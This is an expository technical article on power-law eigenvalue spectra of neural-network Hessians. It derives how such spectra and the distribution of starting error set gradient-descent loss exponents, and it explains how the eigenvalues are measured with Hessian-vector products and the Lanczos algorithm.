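# Power-law eigenvalue spectra in deep learning and the loss curves they imply for gradient descent

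## What are a network's curvature eigenvalues, and what is a power law?

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The loss typically falls fast at first and then ever more slowly, and over long stretches it often follows a power law in training time. One proposed explanation is the curvature of the loss as a function of the parameters. The loss bends sharply along a few directions and hardly at all along most others, and when researchers sort these curvatures from largest to smallest, the values often fall roughly as a power of their rank. Gradient descent, the basic training method, makes faster progress along more sharply curved directions, so a power law in the curvatures could produce a power law in the loss.

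The explanation makes three claims that need separate evidence: that the curvatures follow a power law, that the loss curve follows one, and that the curvatures cause the loss curve's shape. A loss curve can follow a power law for reasons unrelated to curvature, and a power-law spectrum (a set of curvatures that follows a power law) need not produce a power-law loss curve.

### Gradient descent on a curved loss

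Write θ for the list of all p parameters and L(θ) for the loss. The gradient ∇L(θ) lists the slope of the loss in each parameter, and gradient descent repeatedly moves a short way downhill:

θ_(t+1) = θ_t − η ∇L(θ_t)

η is the step size, or learning rate. In practice, each gradient is computed on a small random sample of examples, a mini-batch, which makes the steps noisy. The excess loss then has a bias term, left over from the starting error, and a noise term from the random batches. Full-batch gradient descent, which uses every example at every step, has only the bias term.

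The choice of examples that the loss averages over also matters, because the loss on a fixed training set can keep falling while performance on new examples stalls. *Universal scaling laws in the gradient descent training of neural networks* (Velikanov and Yarotsky, 2021) avoids this problem by analysing the expected loss, which is the average over the whole distribution that the data come from. One-pass training comes close to this in practice because it uses each example once, so the loss on each incoming batch is a loss on new data.

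Near any point θ_0, a quadratic function approximates the loss. For a small displacement Δ,

L(θ_0 + Δ) ≈ L(θ_0) + ∇L·Δ + ½ Δᵀ H Δ

Here H is the Hessian, the p × p matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. Because H is symmetric, it has p mutually perpendicular eigenvectors, and along each one the quadratic is a parabola whose second derivative is the matching eigenvalue λ_i. The loss curves sharply upward along an eigenvector if its eigenvalue is large and positive, barely curves if it is near zero, and curves downward if it is negative. An eigenvector and its eigenvalue together are called a mode, and the rank i numbers the modes from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest.

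At a distance w from the bottom of a valley with curvature λ, the excess loss is ½λw² and the slope is g = λw, so the excess loss also equals g²/(2λ). *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses this second form to estimate how much each mode contributes to a language model's loss. The model has 150 million parameters outside its embedding layers, so its full Hessian would have more than 10^16 entries. Researchers therefore estimate the eigenvalues of such a matrix indirectly instead of writing it out.

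### Two modes and one step size

Take a loss with two modes, one of curvature 1 and one of curvature 0.001. One step of gradient descent subtracts η times the slope, so a distance w from the bottom becomes

w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w

The error along each direction shrinks by its own constant factor at every step, independently of the other. With η = 1, the steep mode reaches its minimum in one step because its error is multiplied by 1 − 1 = 0. The shallow mode's error shrinks by only 0.1% per step, so it takes about 693 steps to halve. After t steps, the remaining fraction of an error is (1 − ηλ)^t, which is close to exp(−ηλt) when ηλ is small. Each mode's excess loss is proportional to its squared error, so it decays approximately as exp(−2ηλt).

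A larger step would speed up the shallow mode, but the steep one sets a limit. At η = 1.9 its factor is −0.9: each step overshoots the bottom and lands slightly closer on the far side. At η = 2.1 the factor is −1.1, every overshoot is longer than the last, and after 100 steps the error has grown nearly 14,000-fold. Convergence requires 1 − ηλ to lie between −1 and 1 for every mode, and the largest eigenvalue is the first to break the condition, hence

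η < 2/λ_1

In the example, η must stay below 2, so the shallow factor stays above 0.998 and halving that error takes at least about 346 steps. A mode is therefore slow when its curvature is small relative to that of the steepest mode.

The limit is exact for a quadratic. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, illustrate it with curvatures 20 and 1, where a step size of 0.09 converges and 0.11 diverges along the steep direction only. They then show that real networks behave differently. Under full-batch gradient descent, the largest eigenvalue tends to rise to 2/η and then hover at or just above it, while the loss keeps falling unevenly. A quadratic with fixed curvature would diverge under the same conditions. For a network, 2/λ_1 is therefore better understood as a level at which training tends to settle than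 as a step size above which it must diverge.

### The Gauss-Newton matrix and the neural tangent kernel

The loss depends on the parameters only through the network's outputs, and this splits the Hessian in two. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, with one row for each output on each of n examples and one column for each parameter. Let H_f hold the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. Then

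H = (1/n) Jᵀ H_f J + R

The first term is the Gauss-Newton matrix. The remainder R is the sum of the outputs' second derivatives, each weighted by the derivative of the loss with respect to that output.

For the usual losses, squared error and cross-entropy, the Gauss-Newton matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Its curvature along a direction v is (Jv)ᵀ H_f (Jv)/n, which can't be negative because these losses never curve downward as functions of the outputs. R can have negative eigenvalues. It vanishes when the network fits every example perfectly, since the slopes that weight it are then zero, so many analyses drop it. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, object that R is the only part of the Hessian with second-order information about the network function, and show that it changes how some training methods perform.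 A language model never fits its data perfectly, so the choice between the Gauss-Newton matrix and the full Hessian matters there. Meterez and colleagues found negative eigenvalues in the full Hessian of their language model. They built their quadratic approximation on the Gauss-Newton matrix, because a quadratic that curves downward in any direction has no minimum.

The Gauss-Newton matrix is also the complete Hessian of a simpler model. Replace the network f by its first-order expansion in the parameters,

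f_lin(θ) = f(θ_0) + J(θ − θ_0)

This model is linear in its parameters, though usually not in its inputs. Its outputs have no second derivatives in the parameters, so R is zero. Linearised training means training this model in place of the network. Researchers can choose which point to expand around. Velikanov and Yarotsky use a perfect minimum, while Meterez and colleagues use checkpoints along a real training run. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) use the random starting point in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*. They prove that, if the step size is small enough, a network stays closer to its linearisation the wider its layers are.

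Linearised training has a description in terms of examples as well as parameters. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) assigns to two inputs x and x′ the inner product of the network's parameter gradients at those inputs:

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

When this value is large, a parameter change that moves the output at x also moves the output at x′. Over n training examples, these values form the matrix JJᵀ. For squared loss with the usual factor of ½, H_f is the identity and the Gauss-Newton matrix is JᵀJ/n. *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto, 2026) uses the fact that JᵀJ/n and JJᵀ/n have the same nonzero eigenvalues. If JᵀJv = μv with μ nonzero, then multiplying both sides by J gives JJᵀ(Jv) = μ(Jv), so μ is also an eigenvalue of JJᵀ, with eigenvector Jv. Swapping J and Jᵀ in this argument proves the converse.

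For example, suppose a network has two parameters, one output and one training example, and the gradient of its output is (3, 4). The Gauss-Newton matrix has rows (9, 12) and (12, 16), and its eigenvalues are 25 and 0. The NTK matrix is the single number 3² + 4² = 25. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to a direction in which the output does not change to first order. Large networks have many zero eigenvalues. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017) finds at least M − N of them in the Gauss-Newton matrix of a single-output network with M parameters and N examples.

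Some authors, including Lee and colleagues, sum the loss over examples instead of averaging it, which omits the factor 1/n. This multiplies every eigenvalue by n but doesn't change the exponent of a power law. The type of loss matters more when comparing spectra. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, H_f is no longer the identity. Dauphin and colleagues show that the Gauss-Newton matrix then has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the product of the NTK and H_f, rather than the NTK alone.

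While the kernel stays fixed, squared-loss training has an exact solution. Lee and colleagues give it in a form equivalent to

f_t − y = exp(−ηΘt)(f_0 − y)

where y stands for the target outputs. The errors on the training examples decay mode by mode, at rates set by the kernel's eigenvalues, just as the parameter errors did above. In networks of ordinary width the internal representation changes during training and the kernel changes with it. This is feature learning, and linearised training leaves it out.

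### Power laws and exponentials

A quantity y follows a power law in x when y = C·x^(−a) for constants C and a. Taking logarithms gives log y = log C − a·log x, so the graph is a straight line of slope −a when both axes are logarithmic. Multiplying x by ten divides y by 10^a, whatever the value of x. Under exponential decay, y = C·exp(−kx), adding a fixed amount to x divides y by a fixed factor. Its graph is straight when only the vertical axis is logarithmic, and it bends downward ever more steeply on log-log axes. *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007) presents this contrast as a quick check on data.

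| x | x^(−1/2) | exp(−x/100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.00005 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 4 × 10^(−44) |

On a quadratic, the loss from a single mode decays exponentially at a fixed step size, so a power-law loss curve has to come from many modes together.

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) note in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* that few empirical phenomena obey a power law for all values. In neural networks, the few largest eigenvalues (the head) are often separated from the many small ones (the tail), and a power law may fit only part of the spectrum.

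### Rank plots, density plots and the letters

A rank plot shows each eigenvalue against its position in the sorted list, and a power law there reads λ_i ∝ i^(−α). A density plot shows how many eigenvalues lie near each value, and a power law there reads p(λ) ∝ λ^(−δ). Both can describe the same spectrum, with different exponents. The link, which Newman explains in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* with word frequencies, is that ranking is a way of counting: exactly i eigenvalues are at least as large as the i-th largest. Under the density law, and provided δ > 1, the number of eigenvalues above λ is

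N(λ) ∝ ∫ x^(−δ) dx (from λ to ∞) ∝ λ^(−(δ−1))

Setting N(λ_i) = i gives i ∝ λ_i^(−(δ−1)), and solving for the eigenvalue gives

λ_i ∝ i^(−1/(δ−1)), so α = 1/(δ−1)

A density exponent of 2 corresponds to a rank exponent of α = 1, so lowering the threshold tenfold means ten times as many eigenvalues exceed it. A density exponent of 3 gives α = ½, and 1.5 gives α = 2. A steeper density gives a flatter rank plot because so many eigenvalues are near the low end that the rank rises a lot while the eigenvalue falls only a little. The density law also needs a lower cutoff, since λ^(−δ) grows without bound as λ approaches zero.

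In *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022) fit a density exponent β of 1.991 for LeNet, a small image classifier, on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and give the rank exponent s as 1.009. Meterez and colleagues use β for the rate at which the excess loss in each mode falls with rank, so their "β < 1" is unrelated to the "β ≈ 2" above.

Other papers use different notation. Velikanov and Yarotsky write ν for the rank exponent and α for the smoothness of the kernel. They also sum the loss over all modes from rank n onward, and this sum falls with exponent κ = β − 1 in the notation below. *Spectral Asymptotics of Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2026) uses s for the rank exponent and α for the power that relates curvature to the size of the gradient's components. *Stochastic Optimization Under Power-Law Spectra* (2026) counts eigenvalues from the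 smallest up, assuming that the share between zero and λ scales as λ^β. This gives a density exponent below 1, so the conversion α = 1/(δ−1) does not hold.

| Symbol | Meaning | Other letters in use |
|---|---|---|
| λ_i | eigenvalue of mode i, largest first | |
| η | step size | |
| t | training time | |
| α | capacity exponent: λ_i ∝ i^(−α) | s (Xie and colleagues), ν (Velikanov and Yarotsky) |
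| β | source exponent: excess loss in mode i ∝ i^(−β) | κ + 1 (Velikanov and Yarotsky) |
| δ | density exponent: p(λ) ∝ λ^(−δ), with α = 1/(δ−1) | β (Xie and colleagues) |
| L* | loss floor, which training approaches but does not go below | |
| ξ | loss exponent: L(t) − L* ∝ t^(−ξ) | γ (Meterez and colleagues) |

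## How can a power-law spectrum make the loss fall as a power law?

Many exponentially decaying modes can add up to a power law because, at any time, gradient descent has removed almost all the loss from the steep modes and very little from the shallow ones. The calculation is simplest for full-batch gradient descent with a fixed step size η on a fixed quadratic with p modes.

Let w_i be the starting distance from the minimum along eigenvector i. Mode i then starts with excess loss E_i = ½λ_i w_i². Since each step multiplies the distance by 1 − ηλ_i, after t steps

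L(t) − L* = Σ E_i (1 − ηλ_i)^(2t) ≈ Σ E_i exp(−2ηλ_i t)

The approximation is good when ηλ_i is small, as it is for the modes that remain late in training. The sum depends on the eigenvalues λ_i, which set how fast each mode decays, and on the starting amounts E_i, which set each mode's weight. The spectrum alone does not determine E_i, which also depends on how far the starting point lies from the minimum in each direction.

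### Source and capacity conditions

Most analyses assume a power law for each list:

λ_i ∝ i^(−α) (capacity condition)

E_i ∝ i^(−β) (source condition)

With α = 1.5 and β = 2, for example, the hundredth mode has a thousandth of the first mode's curvature and a ten-thousandth of its initial excess loss. Theorists usually assume β > 1, which, as Meterez and colleagues point out, keeps the total excess loss finite however many modes there are.

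### Which modes has gradient descent learned by time t?

The factor exp(−2ηλ_i t) stays close to 1 while ηλ_i t is far below 1, and is close to 0 once ηλ_i t is far above 1. At time t, the boundary between learned and unlearned modes is therefore near λ = 1/(ηt). If we choose units in which λ_i = i^(−α) and η = 1, the boundary is where i^(−α) = 1/t, at rank

k(t) ≈ t^(1/α)

Nearly all of the remaining excess loss is in modes beyond this rank. For β > 1, replacing the sum over them by an integral gives

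L(t) − L* ≈ Σ i^(−β) (over i > k) ≈ k^(−(β−1))/(β−1) ∝ t^(−(β−1)/α)

The loss exponent is therefore

ξ = (β − 1)/α

*A Solvable Model of Adaptive Learning Rate Rescaling* (Lavie, Lauditi and Pehlevan, 2026) uses the same argument for a linear model trained on fixed random combinations of its inputs, and obtains the same exponent in different notation.

The two exponents have opposite effects. A larger β leaves less excess loss beyond any given rank, so the loss falls faster. A larger α makes each further mode slower to learn, so the loss falls more slowly. The second statement holds only if β stays fixed, and some papers hold something else fixed. Bach (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of the z-Transform Method in Quadratic Optimization*, and Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, describe the starting error by the squared distance w_i² and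 let that fall as a power of rank, i^(−r). Multiplying by λ_i to get the excess loss gives β = α + r, and the exponent becomes

ξ = 1 + (r − 1)/α

Now a steeper spectrum lowers ξ only if r > 1, and raises it if r < 1. If the starting distances are the same in every direction, then r = 0 and β = α, so ξ = 1 − 1/α. The loss then falls faster when the spectrum is steeper, because shallow directions contribute little to the loss when the distance along them is no larger than along the steep ones.

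### The exact asymptotic

The argument about ranks gives the exponent but only a rough constant, because modes near the boundary are neither fully learned nor untouched. Velikanov and Yarotsky, in *Explicit loss asymptotics in the gradient descent training of neural networks* (2021), supply the constant. Suppose that λ_i approaches Λi^(−α) at large ranks, and that the starting excess loss in all modes from rank i onward approaches Ci^(−(β−1)). Then at late times

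L(t) − L* ≈ C·Γ(ξ + 1)·(2Λt)^(−ξ), with ξ = (β − 1)/α

Here t is continuous time, which equals η times the number of steps. Γ is the Gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers, so that Γ(n + 1) = n! for whole n.

The Gamma function comes from an integral. When the excess loss in mode x is Ex^(−β), the sum over modes is close to

∫ E x^(−β) exp(−2Λt·x^(−α)) dx

Substituting z = 2Λt·x^(−α) moves all the dependence on t outside the integral:

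(E/α)·(2Λt)^(−ξ) ∫ z^(ξ−1) e^(−z) dz (from 0 to ∞)

The remaining integral is Γ(ξ). Since C = E/(β − 1) = E/(αξ) and ξΓ(ξ) = Γ(ξ + 1), this is the formula above.

Velikanov and Yarotsky justify replacing the sum with an integral by splitting the modes at rank t^b, with b between 1/(α+1) and 1/α. The modes before the split have all decayed to an exponentially small remainder, because b is below 1/α. After the split, b being above 1/(α+1) means that the exponent 2λ_i t changes very little from one rank to the next, so the sum there is nearly an integral.

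The source condition in this theorem constrains only the total beyond each rank, so individual modes can hold much more or less than their neighbours. The theorem also holds if finitely many eigenvalues at the head of the spectrum depart from the power law, because their contribution decays exponentially. A large head eigenvalue still slows training, because the step size η must stay below 2/λ_1. If the top eigenvalue is 100 times larger than the value extrapolated from the tail's power law, η must be about 100 times smaller, and reaching the same late loss takes about 100 times as many steps. On log-log axes, this shifts the loss curve to the right without changing its slope.

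Velikanov and Yarotsky (2022), in *Tight Convergence Rate Bounds for Optimization Under Power Law Spectral Conditions*, prove that ordinary gradient descent, which takes finite steps, has the same leading behaviour as the continuous version, including the constant, whenever the step size is below the stability limit. A fixed amount of momentum improves only the constant, though some methods that vary the step size or momentum during training improve the exponent.

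### An example with 10,000 modes

If λ_i = i^(−1.5), E_i = i^(−2) and η = 1, then α = 1.5, β = 2 and ξ = 1/1.5 = 2/3. The excess loss starts at 1.64. For the loss to fall tenfold, t must grow by a factor of 10^(1/ξ) = 10^1.5, or about 32, and for it to fall a hundredfold, t must grow by a factor of 1,000.

After 1,000 steps the boundary is at rank 1,000^(2/3) = 100. The modes beyond it initially contributed about 0.01 to the excess loss. The exact formula gives an excess loss of 0.0057, so the rough argument overestimates it here by a factor of less than two.

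With a finite number of modes the power law must end, because eventually even the shallowest mode starts to decay. This happens when ηλ_p t is about 1, which in these units means

t ≈ p^α

For p = 10,000 and α = 1.5, the cutoff is at 10^6 steps. Cutting off the integral at the last mode gives the values in the right-hand column.

| Steps | Excess loss, infinitely many modes | Excess loss, 10,000 modes |
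|---|---|---|
| 10² | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| 10³ | 0.0057 | 0.0056 |
| 10⁴ | 0.0012 | 0.0011 |
| 10⁵ | 2.6 × 10^(−4) | 1.7 × 10^(−4) |
| 10⁶ | 5.7 × 10^(−5) | 4.0 × 10^(−6) |
| 10⁷ | 1.2 × 10^(−5) | 7 × 10^(−15) |

The finite problem departs from the power law gradually. Its excess loss is about a third below the power law at 10^5 steps and about 1/14 of it at 10^6. After that, the excess loss decays almost exponentially, at the rate of the last mode.

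A loss curve from a small model may not show this exponential drop. Volkova and colleagues consider a problem with infinitely many modes and a model that can move only along the first p of them. This model never reduces the excess loss in the other modes, which adds a constant proportional to p^(−(β−1)) to its loss. In the example the constant is about 10^(−4), so the loss follows the power law until roughly 10^5 steps and then flattens. The exponential drop becomes visible only after subtracting the model's own floor, rather than the lower floor that a larger model could reach. Before the cutoff, the loss is the sum of a floor that doesn't depend on model size, a power of model size and a power of training time. Volkova and colleagues note that the empirical scaling laws for language models also have this form.

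The cutoff can come earlier if the spectrum stops following its power law before the last mode. Velikanov and Yarotsky (2022) estimate by a non-rigorous argument that the loss stops following its own power law after about 1/(ηλ_low) steps, where λ_low is the eigenvalue below which the spectrum no longer follows its power law.

### A check on handwritten digits

The same paper tests the formula on 30,000 MNIST images, using kernel regression with the NTK of an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. The targets are the digits, treated as numbers from 0 to 9. This problem is exactly quadratic, so the eigenvalues and starting errors must determine the loss curve. The test shows whether, for real data, both are close enough to power laws for the formula to be useful.

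The eigenvalues fell with an exponent of about 1.37. The excess loss beyond each rank fell with an exponent of about 0.34, so β ≈ 1.34. The predicted loss exponent is 0.34/1.37, or about 0.25, and the measured loss fell as t^(−0.25) until very late in training. At that rate, reducing the loss tenfold requires training for 10,000 times as long.

This is much slower than a well-known guarantee for gradient descent might suggest. The guarantee puts the excess loss at no more than a constant times D²/(ηt), where D is the distance from the starting point to the minimum, and it appears to promise a fall at least as fast as 1/t. But

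D² = Σ w_i² = Σ 2E_i/λ_i ∝ Σ i^(α−β)

This sum grows without limit as modes are added whenever β − α ≤ 1, or equivalently ξ ≤ 1. With finitely many modes the guarantee still holds, but D is so large that the bound lies far above the actual loss for most of training. The loss still falls even when the distance to the minimum is infinite, because the loss is flattest in the directions where the minimum is farthest away.

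### When most of the error is in the last modes

If β < 1, the sum Σ i^(−β) is dominated by its last terms. The total over p modes is about p^(1−β)/(1−β), and the first k modes hold only a fraction (k/p)^(1−β) of it. Since gradient descent has learned about t^(1/α) modes by time t, the fraction of the excess loss that it has removed is roughly

(t/p^α)^((1−β)/α)

This is small until t approaches p^α. The number of modes now sets the timescale for all of training, whereas for β > 1 it determines only when the power law ends. After p^α steps, the remaining excess loss decays exponentially, as before.

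Take α = 1, β = 0.5 and p = 10^6, again with η = 1 and λ_1 = 1. The critical time is 10^6 steps. The first 1,000 modes hold only about 3% of the starting excess loss, and evaluating the sum gives:

| Steps | Share of the starting excess loss that remains |
|---|---|
| 10³ | 92% |
| 10⁴ | 77% |
| 10⁵ | 40% |
| 10⁶ | 2% |

When β < 1, adding modes makes early progress even slower. With 10^9 modes, 1,000 steps would remove only about a quarter of 1% of the excess loss, whereas less than 1% remained after 1,000 steps in the earlier example with β = 2. On log-log axes, the curve is nearly flat at first and then bends downward more and more steeply, with no straight section whose slope would define ξ. The formula ξ = (β − 1)/α gives a negative number here, which is meaningless as a decay rate. This case matters in practice because Meterez and colleagues measured source exponents below 1 in a language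 model.

At β = 1, every tenfold range of ranks holds the same amount of excess loss. The fraction that remains is then about

1 − (log t)/(α log p)

so the loss falls along a straight line when only the time axis is logarithmic. Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, study a case of this kind that arises from text. Their model predicts the next word from the current word alone, using a linear map and squared loss. The eigenvalues of its Hessian are the frequencies of the words. Under their assumptions about which words follow which, the excess loss falls with rank at the same rate as the frequencies, so β = α. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, in which the k-th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/k, and this puts both exponents at 1.

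For a vocabulary of d words, Kunstner and Bach prove three results about gradient descent in the limit of large d:

| Exponents | Steps needed to reduce the excess loss to a fraction ε |
|---|---|
| α = β < 1 | proportional to d^α·log(1/ε) |
| α = β = 1 | proportional to d^(1−ε) |
| α = β > 1 | proportional to (1/ε)^(α/(α−1)), whatever the size of d |

The last row is the power law with ξ = 1 − 1/α. In the Zipf case, the limiting formula for 32,000 words gives about 90 steps to halve the excess loss and about 5,700 to cut it to a tenth. Their experiment on web text with a vocabulary of that size came close to the predicted curve. They attribute the gap to the finite vocabulary and their simplified model of word frequencies, and warn that convergence to the limit can be slow when α = 1.

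Researchers use "finite-dimensional" for both sides of this boundary. Kunstner and Bach apply it to exponents above 1, where a few large modes account for most of the loss. Meterez and colleagues apply it to β < 1, where the finite number of modes determines when the loss falls.

### What does a loss curve reveal about the spectrum?

So far the argument has run from the two lists to the loss curve. To run it backwards, let F(λ) be the total starting excess loss in all modes with eigenvalue λ or less. Under the source and capacity conditions with β > 1, these are the modes beyond rank λ^(−1/α), and they hold an amount proportional to

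(λ^(−1/α))^(−(β−1)) = λ^((β−1)/α) = λ^ξ

So the loss exponent is the exponent ξ with which F(λ) vanishes as λ approaches zero. Velikanov and Yarotsky (2022) use a source condition that requires F(λ) to be at most a constant times λ^ζ for some ζ. The classical source condition instead requires the sum Σ E_i λ_i^(−ζ) to be finite. For exact power laws, that sum is finite only when ζ is less than ξ, and the constant in the resulting bound grows as ζ approaches ξ. The best bound from the classical condition is therefore too high by a factor of log t, while the condition on F gives the correct rate.

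The paper also proves the converse: if the excess loss under gradient descent approaches a constant times t^(−ξ), then F(λ) must approach a constant times λ^ξ as λ goes to zero. Mathematicians call a result of this kind Tauberian, meaning that it recovers a distribution from the behaviour of an average over it. The proof has four steps:

1. Write x for the factor (1 − ηλ)^(2t) by which a mode of curvature λ has decayed at time t. The excess loss at time t is then the sum of x over all modes, weighted by E_i.
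2. The excess loss at times 2t, 3t and so on is the same weighted sum with x², x³ and so on in place of x. The power law fixes all these values, and so it fixes the weighted sum of any polynomial in x that has no constant term.
3. Polynomials can approximate, from above and from below, a function that equals 1 when x is at least 1/e and 0 otherwise.
4. The weighted sum of that function is the starting excess loss in all modes with curvature below about 1/(2ηt), which is F at that curvature.

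An exact power-law loss therefore determines the distribution of error near zero curvature, including its constant. It does not determine α and β separately, because the exponent is ξ = (β − 1)/α. For example, (α, β) = (1.5, 2) and (1, 5/3) both give ξ = 2/3, but the ten-thousandth eigenvalue is 10^(−6) times the first when α = 1.5 and 10^(−4) times when α = 1.

Replacing each mode i with about √i modes of the same eigenvalue, and dividing its excess loss equally among them, turns the first problem into the second without changing the loss curve. The excess loss in every copy decays at the original rate, so the total loss is the same at every step. But the copies of mode i now have ranks near R, where R is proportional to i^1.5. Their eigenvalue i^(−1.5) is therefore proportional to R^(−1), and the excess loss in each copy, i^(−2)/√i = i^(−2.5), is proportional to R^(−5/3).

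The loss can fall as a power law without a power-law spectrum. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) computes theoretical loss curves for data whose feature frequencies do not follow a power law. The fitted exponent of the loss was 0.977 (predicted 1) when the frequency of feature i was proportional to exp(−0.5i), and 1.983 (predicted 2) when the frequencies decreased linearly with rank.

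F(λ) gives both values of ξ for a quadratic whose eigenvalues follow these frequencies and whose excess loss in each mode is proportional to that mode's eigenvalue. In the exponential case, the excess losses of the modes below λ form a geometric series. Its sum is roughly proportional to its largest term, so F(λ) is roughly proportional to λ and ξ = 1. In the linear case, the eigenvalues are evenly spaced, so the number of modes below λ and their average excess loss are both proportional to λ. F(λ) is therefore proportional to λ², and ξ = 2.

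A power-law spectrum also does not imply any particular loss curve. With α = 1.5, the loss exponent is 0.1 if β = 1.15 and 2 if β = 4, and for β < 1 there is no power law. If the excess loss along the eigenvectors falls exponentially with rank i, as exp(−i), then a spectrum with α = 1 gives a loss that decays roughly as exp(−2√(2t)), faster than any power of t. Predicting ξ from curvature therefore requires measuring both the eigenvalues and how the excess loss is distributed over the eigenvectors.

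## How are the eigenvalues measured, and how is a power law tested?

The full Hessian of a model with 150 million parameters would fill about 90 million gigabytes in single precision (four bytes per number). A vector with one number per parameter fills only 0.6 gigabytes, so practical methods work only with such vectors.

### Multiplying by the Hessian without storing it

For any direction v, the Hessian-vector product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along v. Automatic differentiation can compute it exactly: take the gradient, form its inner product with v, which is a single number, and differentiate that number with respect to the parameters. The second differentiation needs extra memory, because the software must keep a record of how it computed the gradient. A cheaper approximation uses two ordinary gradients:

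Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)] / (2ε)

For the Gauss-Newton matrix, it's enough to multiply v by J, then by H_f, then by Jᵀ.

The finite difference equals the average of Hv over the segment from θ − εv to θ + εv, so a large ε includes curvature from points far from θ. A small ε means subtracting two nearly equal gradients, which magnifies their rounding errors. Granziol and Juarev (2026) show in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* that for a v of length 1, the error from averaging grows as ε² and the error from rounding as u/ε, where u is the relative rounding error of the number format. The best ε is therefore proportional to the cube root of u. They estimate it at 10^(−3) to 10^(−2) in single precision, with typical errors of about 10^(−5), and at about 0.1 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, with errors of about 10^(−2).

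In practice, steps smaller than the theoretical estimate worked better. On Pythia-160M, an open language model with 160 million parameters, isolated large eigenvalues stood out for ε between 10^(−4) and 10^(−3). At 10^(−5) and at 10^(−2), the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. The theoretical estimate assumes that the gradient and the fourth derivatives of the loss are of similar size. If the fourth derivatives were a thousand times larger than the gradient, the best ε would be ten times smaller.

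### The Lanczos algorithm

A product with a vector that has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere gives one column of H, so p products would recover the whole matrix. The Lanczos algorithm estimates the spectrum from a much smaller number m of products:

1. Choose a starting vector q_1 of length 1, usually at random.
2. Compute z = Hq_j and record a_j = q_j·z, the curvature along q_j.
3. Subtract from z its components along q_1, …, q_j. Record the length b_j of what remains, and divide by it to get the next vector, q_(j+1).
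4. After m rounds of steps 2 and 3, build an m × m matrix T with the numbers a_j on its diagonal and the numbers b_j directly above and below it. Compute its eigenvalues and eigenvectors.

The eigenvalues of T are the Ritz values. Each has a weight, the squared first entry of its eigenvector, and the weights add up to 1.

If c_i is the component of q_1 along eigenvector i of H, the squares c_i² also add up to 1 and define a weighted spectrum with weight c_i² at each λ_i. The Ritz values and their weights summarise this spectrum with m points instead of p, and they reproduce its weighted averages of λ, λ² and so on up to λ^(2m−1) exactly. For a random q_1, each c_i² is 1/p on average, so a Ritz value with weight ω represents roughly pω eigenvalues. The method, called stochastic Lanczos quadrature, then estimates ranks for a rank plot by adding up these counts from the largest Ritz value down.

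For example, suppose H has one eigenvalue of 100, nine of 1 and ninety of 0, and q_1 has equal components along all 100 eigenvectors. Two steps give a Ritz value of 99.92 with weight 0.01 and another of 0.089 with weight 0.99. The first is a good estimate of the largest eigenvalue. The second is close to 0.091, the average of the other 99, but doesn't show that they take two different values. A third step recovers all three distinct eigenvalues exactly. The largest is estimated well first because repeated multiplication by H amplifies the component along its eigenvector.

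The same algorithm can measure the excess loss. If q_1 points along the gradient, the weights give the share of the squared gradient in each part of the spectrum, and dividing each share by 2λ converts it to excess loss. Meterez and colleagues estimate the source exponent this way. The algorithm gives running totals over the modes, and taking differences between them amplifies noise, so the researchers first average over ranks from i/2 to 2i.

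### Lost orthogonality and ghost eigenvalues

Step 3 subtracts from z its component along every earlier vector, but in exact arithmetic only the components along the last two can be nonzero. Each Hq_i is a combination of q_1, …, q_(i+1), so it is perpendicular to q_j whenever i < j − 1. Since H is symmetric, q_i·Hq_j = Hq_i·q_j = 0, and Hq_j has no component along q_i to subtract. In exact arithmetic, a program could therefore discard the older vectors.

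But rounding errors leave each new vector with a trace of directions that the algorithm has already found. Multiplication by H amplifies the traces along eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues most, so the algorithm eventually finds the same eigenvalue again. These duplicates, called ghost eigenvalues, waste steps and look like extra modes in the head of the spectrum.

Granziol (2025), in *HessFormer*, compared runs on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and found several ghosts within 25 steps when the program discarded old vectors. A ghost can be recognized by its tiny weight. In another run, one Ritz value had a weight of 10^(−27), whereas a single eigenvalue of a model this size should have a weight of around 1/p, or 7 × 10^(−10), where p is the number of parameters. Granziol recommends fewer than 20 steps when old vectors are discarded, and often uses 10 for the largest models.

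The remedy is reorthogonalisation, which means keeping every vector and carrying out step 3 in full. Meterez and colleagues found that the shortcut lost accuracy at around 100 steps whatever the number format, so they stored all 1,200 vectors for their language model, which took about 750 gigabytes spread over 16 GPUs. Storing the vectors in a 16-bit format reduced accuracy, while double precision was no better than single. Granziol and Juarev found that bfloat16 storage did almost no harm on Pythia-160M, but they were comparing the spectrum's overall shape and outliers, which need less precision than the deep tail. For a model with 120 billion parameters, 1,200 single-precision vectors would take 576 terabytes.

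### How far into the tail do m steps reach?

Meterez and colleagues use the rule of thumb that m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about λ_1/m² with a small relative error. Doubling the number of steps therefore extends the range fourfold.

| Steps | Smallest resolved eigenvalue | Rank reached if λ_i = λ_1/i |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | λ_1/100 | 100 |
| 100 | λ_1/10,000 | 10,000 |
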